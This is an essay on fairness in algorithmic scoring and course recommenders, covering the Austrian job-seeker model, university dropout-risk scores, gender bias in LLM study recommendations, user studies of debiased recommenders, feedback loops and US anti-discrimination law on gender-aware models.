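The Austrian model could have put too many women in the low group and too many in the high one. The complaint about the low group concerned job seekers in general, whose published formula penalised women, while the Vienna study used the formula for young adults, which favoured women. Women's circumstances also differ widely. A childless 23-year-old and a mother with care duties can be at opposite ends of the scale, and a model that gives care duties a large weight will move their scores further apart.

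The definition of success also matters. In the short-term model, three months of work within seven months counted as a success. Achterhold and colleagues suggest that young women may have done well on this measure because they took more short-term jobs. A woman who works for three months and is then unemployed for most of two years counts as a success in the short-term model and a failure in the long-term one. Both predictions could be accurate and still lead to her being denied help, in the short-term model because she will find a job and in the long-term model because she won't keep it.

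Allhutter and colleagues report that, according to the AMS, people under 25 would keep full support whatever their group. If so, the young women in the Vienna study would not have lost any support. The errors still show what this kind of scoring can do when support depends on it.

#### What happened when they evened out the errors

Achterhold and colleagues also tried several fixes, including separate cut-offs for women and men. Some people who stayed unemployed had been wrongly placed in the high group, which gets less support. Separate cut-offs narrowed the gap between women's and men's rates of this error from 19 percentage points to 4, but raised the overall rate from 7% to 11%. These figures imply that the women's rate fell from about 19% to 14% and the men's rose from almost nothing to about 10%, so much of the narrowing came from wrongly placing more men in the high group.

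Another fix worked better on this point. Achterhold and colleagues retrained a logistic regression after giving slightly less weight to women who had found work and slightly more to men who had, so that gender and success were no longer related in the training data. The gap fell from 23 points to 9, and the overall share of people wrongly placed in the high group fell from 13% to 11%. Accuracy dropped from 69% to 66%, which means about six more people misclassified in a test of this size. They consider such losses tolerable. An agency making this trade should at least count how many people lose help and how many gain it, because the size of the gap doesn't show either number.

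### Risk scores inside a chosen major

American universities have had a similar argument about race. In *Major Universities Are Using Race as a "High Impact Predictor" of Student Success* (2021), the news organisation The Markup reported that several large public universities, including Texas A&M, used dropout-risk software from the company EAB with race as an input. At some of them, the software rated Black students as high-risk up to four times as often as white students.

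Universities usually defend such scores as a way to direct help, with advisors calling the students labeled high-risk. But these scores estimated a student's risk within their chosen major. An advisor who sees a high risk in engineering can offer tutoring, which costs money and takes months, or suggest an easier major, which lowers the score immediately. If the use of race has raised Black students' scores, they hear that suggestion more often than white students with the same grades.

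Texas A&M responded to the report by dropping race from its model, which was reasonable given how advisors could use the scores. Dropping race wouldn't necessarily have brought the groups' risk ratings close together, because the remaining features could still carry some of the same information. It might also have moved some Black students who needed help down the list, although the dropout study by Yu and colleagues suggests that leaving out such attributes makes little difference when a model has a full term of grades. The university could have gone further by using one tool to flag students for help, without comparing majors, and another to help students explore majors, without showing a risk score.

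### When a chatbot knows the student's gender

Gender can become an input to a chatbot's recommendations without a developer choosing it as a feature, because a student may mention it when asking for advice. *Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect on recommendations using 360 invented students, one for each combination of three gender labels (male, female and transgender), three economic classes and 40 nationalities. The researchers asked three language models to recommend three universities and master's programmes for each student, and repeated every request ten times because the answers vary.

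To score how well the recommended programmes matched a student's interests, they sorted both into five broad subjects, then divided the number of subjects in both lists by the number in either. If a student is interested only in engineering and the model recommends one engineering and one social science programme, the score is 1/2.

| Model | Male | Female | Transgender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
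| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

All three models matched male students best. They tended to recommend engineering and computer science to men, social sciences and development studies to women, and gender studies and social work to transgender students.

These scores are hard to interpret on their own because the basic request didn't say what the student wanted to study, so a model might fall back on which students usually enrol in which subjects. A second version of the request gives clearer evidence because it said the students were studying engineering and had a strong record and excellent internships. Women and transgender students still got many suggestions in social policy. Those details are nearly everything a model needs to choose a field, so gender should add almost nothing.

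The accuracy argument can't justify this, because nobody fitted a weight for gender to any outcome. The association came from internet text, and it made the recommendations less consistent with the one thing the student had said about her studies.

The three models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. Shailya and colleagues caution that larger or commercial systems may behave differently, and chatbots have improved so much since then that these scores are weak evidence of what a student would get today. A university that plans to offer a chatbot should test the system it intends to use by sending the same request many times with each gender and with none, then comparing the recommended programmes. The request with no gender is needed to tell whether women are losing suggestions or men are gaining them.

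### Can a lower score be a correction?

Including gender is clearly justified in one of these cases, where the mathematics grade overstates women's preparation. The blind model then predicts grades that are too high for women and too low for men, and adding gender fixes the error. This can reasonably be called a fairness correction, but the unfairness was to men. The blind model keeps the programming course from a man with a 2.9 in mathematics, who can expect a 3.1 in programming, while showing it to a woman who can expect a 2.9. He has a real complaint, and a defender of the aware model should say openly that it helps him, instead of presenting it as something done for women.

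If including gender lowers women's recommendations for a course because its grading is biased against them, it isn't a fairness correction, because a correction would raise their recommendation scores. If women do worse because the course is hostile to them, the prediction is accurate, and changing the model can't fix the unfairness in the classroom. Lowering women's recommendations also can't compensate for an earlier disadvantage, unless a low score gets them something they need.

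That exception covers part of the Austrian model. A deduction that kept a woman out of the high group would have brought her more support, and one could fairly call it a correction if her chances really were worse than a man's. A deduction that put her in the low group would have denied her training. The AMS defended that deduction as realistic, not as a correction, and this defence needs evidence that the training would not have helped her.

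A university that doesn't yet know why women's grades are lower could use the gender-blind model to list courses and the gender-aware prediction only to offer help. The woman with a 3.1 would see the programming course and be offered a tutor. If the grading turns out to be biased, the university has wasted some tutoring. If she is underprepared or the course is badly taught, the tutor can help her. Offering help by gender carries some risk of stigma, so it would be better to open the tutoring to anyone who asks.

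The man with a 2.9 still wouldn't see the course. The university could include him by lowering the cut-off to 2.8 for everyone, but that would also show the course to women with a 2.8, who have only about a 31% chance of a B. That may be acceptable if the list has room for an extra course.

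## How students respond to adjusted recommendations

A university can even out its recommendations by adding a penalty during training, or by swapping courses afterwards, as FaiREO does. Both methods change only what students see, so they do nothing for women who scroll past a recommended programming course.

In the two main studies, people rated lists from an adjusted and an unadjusted recommender. On average they preferred the unadjusted one, though the reasons are less clear than the first study suggests.

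### A recommender built from "likes"

In *When Biased Humans Meet Debiased AI*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a version of Islam and colleagues' career recommender on students. The recommender was trained on data from 16,619 Facebook users, 60% of them women, who had liked about 143,000 different pages and declared 1,380 college majors, not all of them real. Its first model turns each person's likes into a vector of 100 numbers, and its second turns that vector into a probability for each major.

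The adjustment happens between the two models. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, and the average woman's was (0.2, 0.5) and the average man's (0.8, −0.3). Subtracting the man's vector from the woman's gives (−0.6, 0.8), which has length one and serves as the gender direction. A student with the vector (1, 2) lies 1 × (−0.6) + 2 × 0.8 = 1 unit along it. Subtracting one unit of the gender direction from the student's vector leaves (1.6, 1.2), which has no component in that direction. The same step gives the average woman and man identical vectors.

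Wang and colleagues compared this adjusted system with a gender-aware one, which used separate models for women and men. On past data, the adjusted system had a smaller average gap between women's and men's predicted scores for a major, at 1.19 against 1.45 for the gender-aware system. Its top 20 suggestions were also more accurate, scoring 0.0089 against 0.0065 on a scale where 1 means that everyone's real major tops their list.

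Those accuracy figures are tiny. If each user had declared one major, listing all 1,380 majors in random order would have scored about 0.005. Low scores are understandable, because it is hard to guess someone's exact major from their taste in films and brands, but "fairer without any loss of accuracy" means little when there was so little to lose. The fairness gain is also unstable. In *Do Humans Prefer Debiased AI Algorithms?* (2022), an earlier report on the project, the gap fell only from 1.14 to 1.12.

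### What 202 students would consider

The researchers then recruited 202 students at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, about half of them women. Each student rated 48 well-known items, such as books and brands, and received three suggested majors. The researchers randomly chose which system each woman or man got, but always gave the adjusted one to the few students who were non-binary or did not give a gender.

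The two systems' recommendations differed as intended. The gender-aware system suggested computer science and mechanical engineering only to men, while the adjusted system suggested computer science to women and men at similar rates.

For each major, students said whether they would consider it as a future career. A yes counted as 1, "I don't know" as 0.5 and a no as 0. The aware system averaged 0.372 and the adjusted one 0.279, a statistically significant difference.

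Students also said whether they thought women or men dominated each field. Average acceptance was 0.36 when the field matched the student's own gender, 0.34 when there was no clear match or mismatch, and 0.23 when the other gender dominated. Men accounted for nearly all of this difference. Their acceptance was 0.47 for fields they saw as male-dominated and 0.15 for fields they saw as female-dominated, while women's acceptance hardly differed between the two. Wang and colleagues suggest that male-dominated jobs attract women because they often pay more and carry higher status.

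Wang and colleagues call perceived gender imbalance a determining factor in acceptance, but based on their own figures, it seems to explain only a small part of the difference between the systems. Mismatched majors made up 15% of the aware system's suggestions and 25% of the adjusted system's. Acceptance was about 0.13 lower for mismatched majors, so ten more of them in every hundred suggestions would lower the average by 0.013, a seventh of the 0.093 gap. Even if every extra mismatch had gone to a man, the mismatches would explain only about a third of the gap.

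The rest may be because the adjusted system also dropped the constant that reflects each major's overall popularity, so it may have suggested more obscure majors that few people of either gender wanted. And according to the earlier report, only 18% of participants were still open to suggestions about their major.

### A larger test in Germany

Krause, Göritz and Gratz (2025), in *The Effect of Gender De-biased Recommendations*, criticised the design on similar grounds and ran a larger study. They objected to the missing popularity constant and to training the adjusted system on women and men together, which gave it at least two thirds more data than either of the aware models. They also showed that the fairness measure can mislead, because dividing every score by ten cuts the measured gap by 90% without changing any of the lists.

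Their recommender covered 100 adult-education courses, in subjects such as yoga, languages and leadership, and learned from the choices of 210 women and 74 men. The new adjustment resembles Pope and Sydnor's method of scoring everyone at the average gender. The model fits

score = match with the person's tastes + the course's general appeal + its extra appeal to the person's gender

and then drops the last term when it makes recommendations. If a vegan Black Forest cake class appeals mostly to women, the general term keeps its overall appeal and the gender term absorbs the difference. This method narrowed the average gap between a course's rank on women's and men's lists from 3.8 places to 1.4, compared with 2.2 for the subtraction method, at almost no cost in accuracy.

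The study analysed 762 German speakers, half of them women. Each person chose one course from four in ten rounds, then rated five suggestions from either the adjusted or the standard system. On average, participants rated the standard system higher for quality and for satisfaction with the courses, which is consistent with the American result. However, the effect was small, as the system people got explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

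Findings differ on which gender resists adjusted recommendations. In Germany, women preferred the standard system, while men slightly, but not significantly, preferred the adjusted one. In Maryland, men, but not women, avoided fields dominated by the other gender. Krause and colleagues point out that women supplied 74% of their training data, so the standard system may have served women better. Evening classes are also less tied to a person's identity than a career is. These studies don't yet support a firm claim that women, or men, resist adjusted recommendations.

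The German result also provides no direct evidence about adding gender as a feature, because the standard system didn't use it. When the researchers left the gender term on, women's and men's recommendations differed more than under the standard system, but participants did not see those lists.

### Wishes or stereotypes?

These results can be read as showing that people know what they like and that designers should respect it. On this reading, a woman who would rather learn Spanish than take a leadership class is not making a mistake. A recommender that ranks the courses she prefers lower to balance the statistics puts the designer's aims ahead of her interests, and she may stop using it.

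This reading implies that the designer should leave the lists alone, but it supports a gender-aware model less than it seems to. Respecting a woman's wishes means using *her* wishes, and a gender-aware model partly replaces them with those of other women. The chatbots that Shailya and colleagues tested fail this standard completely, because they suggested social policy to women who had said they were engineers.

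Alternatively, stereotypes may have shaped the preferences themselves. Wang and colleagues cite research in which kindergarten girls already chose mostly traditionally female jobs. In their own data, students who said they didn't mind working in a field dominated by the other gender accepted such majors about as readily as other majors. Students who were neutral or did mind avoided them, which looks more like a reaction to who works in a field than to the work itself.

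A designer who accepts this reading would keep the adjusted list and try to make it more persuasive. In a follow-up survey of 20 participants, Wang and colleagues asked what would help. Explaining the bias scored highest, at 4.2 out of 5, followed by offering the field as a minor alongside the student's current major, at 4.1. Success stories scored 3.3, and one participant objected that they make the underrepresented group look like an anomaly.

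Krause and colleagues tested the most popular suggestion, an explanation of the adjustment. Half their participants read a short text saying that recommenders tend to repeat gender stereotypes and that this one had removed them. The text had no significant effect on ratings. A longer or better explanation might work, but people are evidently poor at predicting what would persuade them.

Wang and colleagues also raise a possibility that fits neither reading, which is that someone with no prejudice may avoid a field because they expect discrimination there. If so, trying to persuade them to enter it is the wrong response, and could do harm if they are right. A university would do better to give honest information about the course and the job, and to fix whatever problems it controls.

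A trial could distinguish between these explanations, which ratings of course titles can't do. The university would add a well-matched but untypical course to some students' lists at random, then compare how many enrol, finish and would choose it again. If the students who enrol because of the recommendation are as satisfied as those who sought the course out, their earlier reluctance didn't reliably predict what they would enjoy. If many drop out, either the recommender should have given their reluctance more weight or the course needs improving. Until it has the results, the university could keep most of each list as the student would want it and reserve one place for such a course.

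### Does encouragement change what women study?

Both studies measured what people said, which may differ from what they do when a degree is at stake. The closest thing to a field test of a recommender used paper brochures. Georgetown University describes a study in which the researcher Brodnax added them to advising sessions at Indiana University's freshman orientation to show students how a technology course would fit their interests and degree requirements. Students who got the brochure were more likely to register for a technology course.

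Information about performance has had less effect. Owen (2023), in *College major choice and beliefs about relative performance*, ran a randomised trial with about 5,700 students in introductory science, technology and economics courses at the University of Michigan. Women tended to overestimate the grades of students who went on to major in these subjects, and men tended to underestimate them. Telling students how their performance compared with others' closed about a third of each gap in beliefs. It did not make women more likely to major in these fields over the next five semesters, and adding explicit encouragement for high performers worked no better. If anything, the information seemed to discourage students who had been overconfident.

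Generic encouragement can widen the gender gap. *Promoting Female Interest in Economics* (2020) reports an experiment in which more than 2,000 economics students received messages about the major, some stressing careers or earnings. *'Shortcuts' to increase female enrollment in economics may backfire, study cautions* (2021) reports that the messages attracted men but did not change women's choices.

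A trial at the University of Illinois, described in J-PAL's *Information and Gender Differences in University Economics Courses and Majors*, likewise found no effect on the gender gap in choosing economics. But among students who had received information about earnings, women whose introductory grade was lower than they had expected became about 10% less likely to take another economics course, while men in the same position became 6% more likely. If a recommender displays predicted grades that are too optimistic, it could cause women the same disappointment, and the department could lose students it was trying to attract.

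Meeting women who work in a field has worked better than sending students messages. In *Gender Differences in the Choice of Major*, successful women who had studied economics at the same university visited introductory classes. Women in those classes became 8 percentage points more likely to major in economics, from a base of 9%. In a French experiment covering 20,000 high school students, 56 female scientists gave one-hour classroom sessions. *Do female role models reduce the gender gap in science?* reports that the share of final-year girls entering selective science programmes rose from 11% to 14.5%, and that high achievers accounted for most of the increase. The later version, *How Effective are Female Role Models in Steering Girls Towards Stem?*, reports that the most effective sessions improved students' view of scientific careers without dwelling on how few women have them. This fits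 the Maryland student's complaint about success stories.

These trials show that women's choices can change, which counts against treating their current preferences as fixed. But an on-screen recommendation is more like an email than a visit, so a university shouldn't expect a re-ranked list to produce the French or economics results. The main results also concern enrolment rather than grades, so the university would have to check for itself how the additional women did.

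### How today's list becomes tomorrow's data

Even a small response can matter because it repeats each time the model is retrained. Some students enrol in courses partly because the recommender suggested them. The university then trains the next model on records that include those enrolments, so the next students see recommendations that reflect the earlier ones.

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated 20 rounds of recommendations using a million real film ratings from 4,331 men and 1,709 women. In each round, simulated users picked films from their lists, mostly from near the top, and the system learned from the picks. Popular films became more popular. Women's recorded tastes drifted further from where they had started than men's did, and moved towards those of the mostly male group as a whole. The gap between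 women and men narrowed, but only because the system's record of what women liked became less accurate, so a shrinking gap is not always a sign of fairness.

A feedback loop can create a bias as well as amplify one. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) simulates a platform where newcomers replace users who leave. The simulated platform settles into a biased state even though neither group was underrepresented at the start.

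For courses, the outcome depends on how the recommender turns records into lists. The following numbers are an invented illustration. Students choose between programming and design, and there are equal numbers of women and men. As before, 45% of women and 55% of men would choose programming if left to themselves, but because of past steering, last year's figures were 30% and 70%. As in the model in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), each student follows the recommender with probability η and otherwise chooses alone. The gap between men and women in the next year is then

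(1 − η) × (gap in their own choices) + η × (gap in recommendations)

With η at one half, three recommenders give very different results.

| What the recommender does | Gap last year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests programming to each gender at last year's rate | 40 points | 25 | 17.5 | 13.8 |
| Suggests each gender's more common choice to everyone in it | 40 points | 55 | 55 | 55 |
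| Suggests programming to women and men at the same rate | 40 points | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Both recommenders use gender. The first slows down a change that would have happened anyway, and the second makes the gap worse than it has ever been. A model that isn't given gender but has strong proxies for it could behave like either one.

The third row assumes that students follow every suggestion equally readily, but the user studies give some reason to doubt this. Suppose students follow a typical suggestion half the time but an untypical one, such as programming for a woman or design for a man, only a quarter of the time. Balanced lists then produce a gap of about 19 points, almost twice the 10 points there would be with no recommender, because students more often follow the suggestions that fit the stereotype.

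An audit of the lists alone would not show how students respond to them. The university needs to record what it showed each student and to give a random group no recommendations, for comparison. Without those records, the next model will treat choices influenced by the old lists as students' own preferences.

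## What United States law allows

The United States rule most relevant to course recommenders covers the tests and other materials that schools use to advise students. It took effect in July 1975, when career guidance materials were on paper, as part of the regulations under Title IX, the 1972 statute against sex discrimination in federally funded education. The current text is section 106.36 of title 34 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2025).

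### The counselling rule

The rule bars discrimination by sex in counselling or guidance. It also bars schools from using different materials for women and men, or materials that "permit or require different treatment" by sex, unless the different materials cover the same occupations and interest areas and the school shows that using them is "essential to eliminate sex bias".

If a test or other instrument places a substantially disproportionate number of one sex in a course of study or classification, the school must also make sure that the cause is not discrimination in the instrument or in how staff apply it. If a class is heavily skewed toward one sex, the school must similarly make sure that discrimination in counselling is not the cause.

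*Education Department takes 2024 Title IX rule off the books* (Modan, 2026) reports that the Department of Education was due to formally repeal the Biden administration's Title IX regulations on 29 September 2026. Those regulations did not amend section 106.36, which last changed in May 2020, so the repeal should leave it unchanged. The department's *Rescinding Guidelines for Eliminating Discrimination and Denial of Services* (2026), a rule of 23 July, confirms that the Title IX regulations stay in force.

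No reported court decision seems to apply the rule to a recommender, so we have to work out its effect from the wording. An aware model treats students differently by sex, since changing only the gender code changes the predicted grade. The university therefore needs the exception, which refers to "different materials". That phrase fits the separate men's and women's forms of the Strong inventory, which its publisher merged in 1974, better than it fits one model with a gender input. A strict reader could conclude that an aware model never qualifies. A more generous reader would treat the formulas for women and men as two sets of materials inside one program. Both formulas score the same catalogue, so they would meet the first condition.

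Even on the generous reading, the university must show that using gender is "essential" to eliminating sex bias. In the version of the programming course where women earn 0.4 more than men with the same mathematics grade, a blind model predicts grades 0.2 too low for women. The university can show that this is a sex bias in the ordinary sense and that adding gender removes it. But gender isn't essential if something else would also remove the bias. If a short questionnaire about past programming explained the gap, the university would have to use that instead.

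In the version where women earn 0.4 less, the university would have to show that offering the course to fewer women is essential to eliminate sex bias. It could show this if the mathematics grade overstates women's preparation, but not if biased grading or a hostile course explains the gap. A university that hasn't investigated the cause can't meet this requirement.

With the spread of mathematics grades assumed earlier, the aware model shows the course to 63% of one sex and 37% of the other in either version, while the blind model shows it to half of each. If a recommendation counts as a "classification", the duty to check also applies to the disproportion that adding gender creates. The duty doesn't impose a quota, and a university can leave the disproportion in place if it finds that discrimination isn't the cause. But a university can't check without knowing which students are women,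 so the rule gives universities a legal reason to record gender for audits, even if they never use it to score anyone.

### Who is not covered

Title IX applies to "recipients" of federal money. If a university receives any federal money, including grants and loans that students use to pay their fees, Title IX covers all of its operations. A commercial course platform that takes no federal money is not covered.

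A university can't avoid the regulations by buying its recommender from such a company, because the university still uses it to counsel students. The regulations also require a university that treats another provider's courses as part of its own programme to have a procedure for assuring itself that the provider does nothing the regulations would forbid the university to do. A university that gives credit for courses on a platform that ranks them by gender will have trouble meeting this requirement.

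The Department of Justice's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Sex in Education Programs and Activities*, an older copy of the regulations, lists as exempt institutions that train people for military service or the merchant marine, and religious institutions so far as the rules conflict with their tenets. Other federal agencies have their own Title IX regulations for the education they fund. The eCFR's *Counseling and use of appraisal and counseling materials* (2026) shows the same counselling rule in the National Archives' regulations as of June 2026.

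The Supreme Court has let individuals sue under Title IX since *Cannon v. University of Chicago* (1979). But in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), it held that they cannot sue to enforce regulations against disparate impact under Title VI, the parallel statute on race, colour and national origin. By the same reasoning, a student could probably sue over a model that scores her by gender, but only the government could act against a university that never checked a skewed list of recommendations.

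Section 106.3(b) also helps people who want to compensate. As the Department of Justice copy gives it, a school may take affirmative action to overcome conditions that limited one sex's participation, even if nobody has found that the school discriminated. A university could rely on this to invite women to a programming course that few women take. It is less clear whether the university could also rely on it to put gender in a counselling tool, because courts usually let a specific rule prevail over a general one, and the specific rule for counselling tools requires proof that the difference is essential.

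### The constitutional test for public universities

A state university must also satisfy the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment. Since *Craig v. Boren* (1976), a government that classifies people by sex has had to show that the classification serves an important objective and is substantially related to achieving it. This test, called intermediate scrutiny, is easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny, the test for race, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored means.

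In *Craig*, Oklahoma used arrest data to defend a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Among those aged 18 to 20, 2% of men had been arrested for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of women. The men's rate was eleven times the women's, but the Court found the link between sex and drunk driving too tenuous, because the law restricted every young man on account of that 2%. In the programming course, the ratio is smaller but the percentages are much larger. In the version where women do worse, 58% of men and 42% of women would earn at least a B. A deduction from every woman's score would also lower the scores of the 42% who would earn at least a B.

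*United States v. Virginia* (1996) made the test stricter in practice. The Virginia Military Institute admitted only men and argued that its harsh training suited few women. The Court accepted that most women would not choose the school, but ruled that the state could not exclude those who would. The state needed an "exceedingly persuasive justification" that it had actually acted on, not one its lawyers thought up afterwards, and it could not rely on broad generalisations about what women and men can do or prefer.

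*Orr v. Orr* (1979) is relevant to a university that could ask students about their experience. Alabama allowed divorce courts to order alimony from husbands but not from wives, and defended the rule as help for needy women. But those courts already examined each couple's finances, so they didn't have to use sex as a proxy for need. A university with a questionnaire or a placement test is in a similar position. Intermediate scrutiny doesn't require the least restrictive method, but a court would want to know why the university inferred students' preparation from their gender when it could have measured that preparation directly.

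An accuracy defence would be hard to win under these cases. Good academic advice is probably an important enough objective, but gender's relation to it is weak. In the worked example, a model that used gender made the right recommendation for about 71% of students, compared with about 70% for a model that did not. Evidence of a consistent error about one sex would help a university more than evidence of overall accuracy.

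### Cases that point different ways

The Supreme Court has accepted compensation more readily than accuracy as a reason for treating men and women differently, at least when the benefit went to women. *Califano v. Webster* (1977) concerned Social Security pensions, which depended on average past earnings. The formula then in force let a woman exclude three more low-earning years from her average than a man could. If a woman and a man each earned $500 a month for sixteen years and $300 a month for three, her pension would be based on an average of $500 and his on about $468.

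The Court unanimously upheld the formula. Congress had adopted it to make up for some of the harm done by employers who barred women from many jobs and paid them less in others. The programming course is a close comparison because there, too, an institution adjusts a number that unfair treatment has lowered. But Congress had a record of discrimination across the whole labour market, and a university would need its own evidence about its courses or the schools its students come from.

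*Mississippi University for Women v. Hogan* (1982) showed the limits of *Webster*. A state nursing school refused to admit men and called this compensation for women. But women had earned 94% of the state's nursing degrees in 1970, so they had no disadvantage in nursing to correct. Under *Hogan*, a state can favour one sex as compensation only if that sex is actually disadvantaged in the relevant field. A public university might therefore defend extra recommendations for women in programming, but it could hardly defend them in nursing, where the same argument would favour men.

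Neither case supports lowering women's recommendations. A university would have to defend that on accuracy, and *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978) is the main obstacle. The department's pension plan took 14.84% more from women's pay than from men's, because women live longer on average and so draw pensions for longer. Although nobody disputed the averages, the Court held that the plan violated Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination, because the statute protects individuals. Many women do not live as long as the average man, and each of them paid extra for a benefit she would never receive. The Court asked whether the employer would have treated a woman differently if she had been a man, and it plainly would have.

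An aware recommender fails that test in both versions of the course. A man with a 3.1 in mathematics loses the recommendation because of his sex when women do better on average, and a woman with a 3.1 loses it because of hers when women do worse. *Manhart* is about an employment statute, so it doesn't directly govern a university's advice to students, but courts often look to Title VII when they interpret Title IX. A university could answer that students are free to ignore a suggestion, unlike a pay deduction. That lessens the harm, but the student is still treated differently because of sex.

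The Wisconsin Supreme Court was more willing to accept accuracy as a reason for using gender in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Loomis objected that his sentencing judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending and takes gender into account. The parties disagreed about how the tool used gender, but the court thought the disagreement didn't matter. Men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored gender would misjudge both. The court reasoned that if including gender promoted accuracy, it served defendants as well as institutions and had no discriminatory purpose.

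*Loomis* is the strongest judicial support for the accuracy argument, but that support is limited. Loomis claimed a violation of due process, the right to fair procedure, rather than equal protection, so the court never applied the test from *Craig*. The court also found that he hadn't shown that the judge relied on gender, whereas a recommender with a gender feature relies on it every time. The decision binds only Wisconsin courts, and the US Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case in 2017 set no precedent.

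### The 1991 ban on adjusting test scores

After the dispute over within-group scoring of the federal aptitude test, Congress amended Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The amendment bars employers and employment agencies from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, using different cut-offs, or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin when they select or refer candidates for employment or promotion.

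The ban has no exception for good motives. A staffing firm would break it by adding points to women's test scores or by using a different cut-off for each sex, even if those cut-offs were the most accurate possible. It is the clearest American rule against several of the methods already described, including separate cut-offs.

The ban on separate norms for men and women covers only jobs and promotions. A university can therefore use such norms on an interest inventory for career advice without breaching the ban, although the Title IX rule still applies. An employer who used the same normed scores to choose recruits would breach it. A university careers office that ranks students and refers the top ones to employers may count as an employment agency, in which case the ban could apply to it too.

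Courts have also allowed some different standards for men and women. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a man failed the FBI's training because he did 29 push-ups, one short of the men's minimum, while women needed 14. A federal appeals court held that an employer may set different fitness standards that reflect physical differences and are equally hard for each sex to meet. That reasoning won't easily apply to programming, since no one has shown a physiological reason for women and men to need different mathematics grades.

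It is unclear whether the ban covers a model that takes gender as an input. Such a model produces one score for each person and never "adjusts" an earlier one. A court could accept that distinction or decide that including gender in the formula does what Congress prohibited.

Title VII leaves employers some room to compensate for underrepresentation in ways other than adjusting test scores. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a California county's decision to promote a woman with an interview score of 73 over a man with 75. The county had no women in its 238 skilled craft jobs and counted her sex as one factor under an affirmative action plan. The Court has never overruled *Johnson*, but its current members might read it narrowly.

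### Does designing with gender count as disparate treatment?

Affirmative action is a defence, and a designer needs one only for something the law otherwise forbids. Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that much attribute-aware design needs no such defence. She writes about race, mainly in employment. In her view, lawyers and computer scientists often assume that any method that takes account of race is a racial preference. They then ask whether it can be justified without first asking whether anyone has been treated worse because of race.

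Suppose an employer finds that its hiring model underrates Black applicants because the training data are poor, and builds a better one. Some white applicants will rank lower than before. Kim argues that they had no right to the ranking a faulty model gave them, so losing it isn't discrimination. The employer had race in mind when it replaced the model, but it judged every applicant by the same improved standard.

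The main obstacle to this argument is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the candidates who had passed. Kim reads the case as being about identifiable people who had studied for a particular test and then lost what they had earned. The Court's opinion also allows an employer to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance.

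Under her argument, a university could audit its course recommender by gender, re-mark exam scripts to find biased grades, or ask students about their programming experience. When two gender-blind models are equally accurate, it could also choose the one that leaves the smaller gap. These steps all happen before any student gets a list, and none makes a student's score depend on that student's gender. Pope and Sydnor's method also looks fairly safe because it scores every student using the same average value for gender.

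The argument is much weaker for an aware model, where gender helps to set the individual's score. Kim does not maintain that every such use is lawful, and the model readily meets *Manhart*'s test for sex discrimination, because a person's score could change if only their gender were different. Hellman defends some of these uses, arguing that using a protected attribute to decide which other information to rely on need not be disparate treatment. In the earlier example of the sales firm, managers' ratings predict men's sales but not women's, and a model that ignores the ratings for women doesn't count anyone's sex against them. That is a reasonable moral distinction, but no Supreme Court decision adopts it, and it wouldn't cover a flat 0.4 added to or taken from every woman's grade.

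In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), Jason Bent instead examines race-aware design as a form of affirmative action and concludes that statutes and the Constitution leave some room for it. If Kim is right, a university can fix a biased model without first proving past discrimination. If the fix needs an affirmative action defence, the university has to gather that proof, and the defence has become riskier since Kim and Bent wrote.

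Penalties applied during training are the hardest to classify. The finished model doesn't use gender, so two students who differ only in gender get the same score. But the designer chose the penalty to raise one group's recommendation rate, and under *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a neutral rule is intentional discrimination if officials adopt it because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. A man who lost a recommendation could argue that the penalty meets this test. The university would answer that it was removing a bias, and it would again need evidence that the bias existed.

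### What the 2023 admissions ruling means for sex

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The majority objected that the universities' goals were too vague for a court to measure and that their racial categories were crude. It also objected that race counted against some applicants competing for limited places, and that the programmes relied on stereotypes and had no end date.

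The ruling didn't change the test for sex classifications. The Court applied strict scrutiny, which is the test for racial classifications, and Title VI, which does not cover sex. *Webster* and *Hogan* remain good law. Even the Department of Education's July 2026 rule, which cites the decision to support the claim that using race, colour or national origin to assign benefits is presumptively unconstitutional, does not list sex there.

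A lawyer for a disappointed male student would still borrow the reasoning, and several of the objections apply to a recommender that uses gender. A binary gender field is a crude category. If a programming course has 40 places, recommending it to more women can cost men places. A court may also ask when the adjustment will end if no review date is set. A university that uses gender could prepare for these objections by stating which error it is correcting, re-estimating the gap every year, and no longer using gender once the gap has closed. The comparison is weaker when a course has unlimited places and the recommendation list has room for another suggestion.

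Men can bring such claims on the same terms as women. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Title VII sets the same standard of proof for members of majority groups as for anyone else.

### Federal policy since 2025

Federal policy has turned against disparate-impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts" (Department of Education, 2026). The Department of Justice (2025) removed this liability from its Title VI regulations on 10 December 2025. The Education Department did the same on 24 July 2026, in a rule that took effect immediately. Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026), in *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI*, expect legal challenges and note that the department's civil rights office will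 now pursue only intentional discrimination. State civil rights laws and Title VII remain in force.

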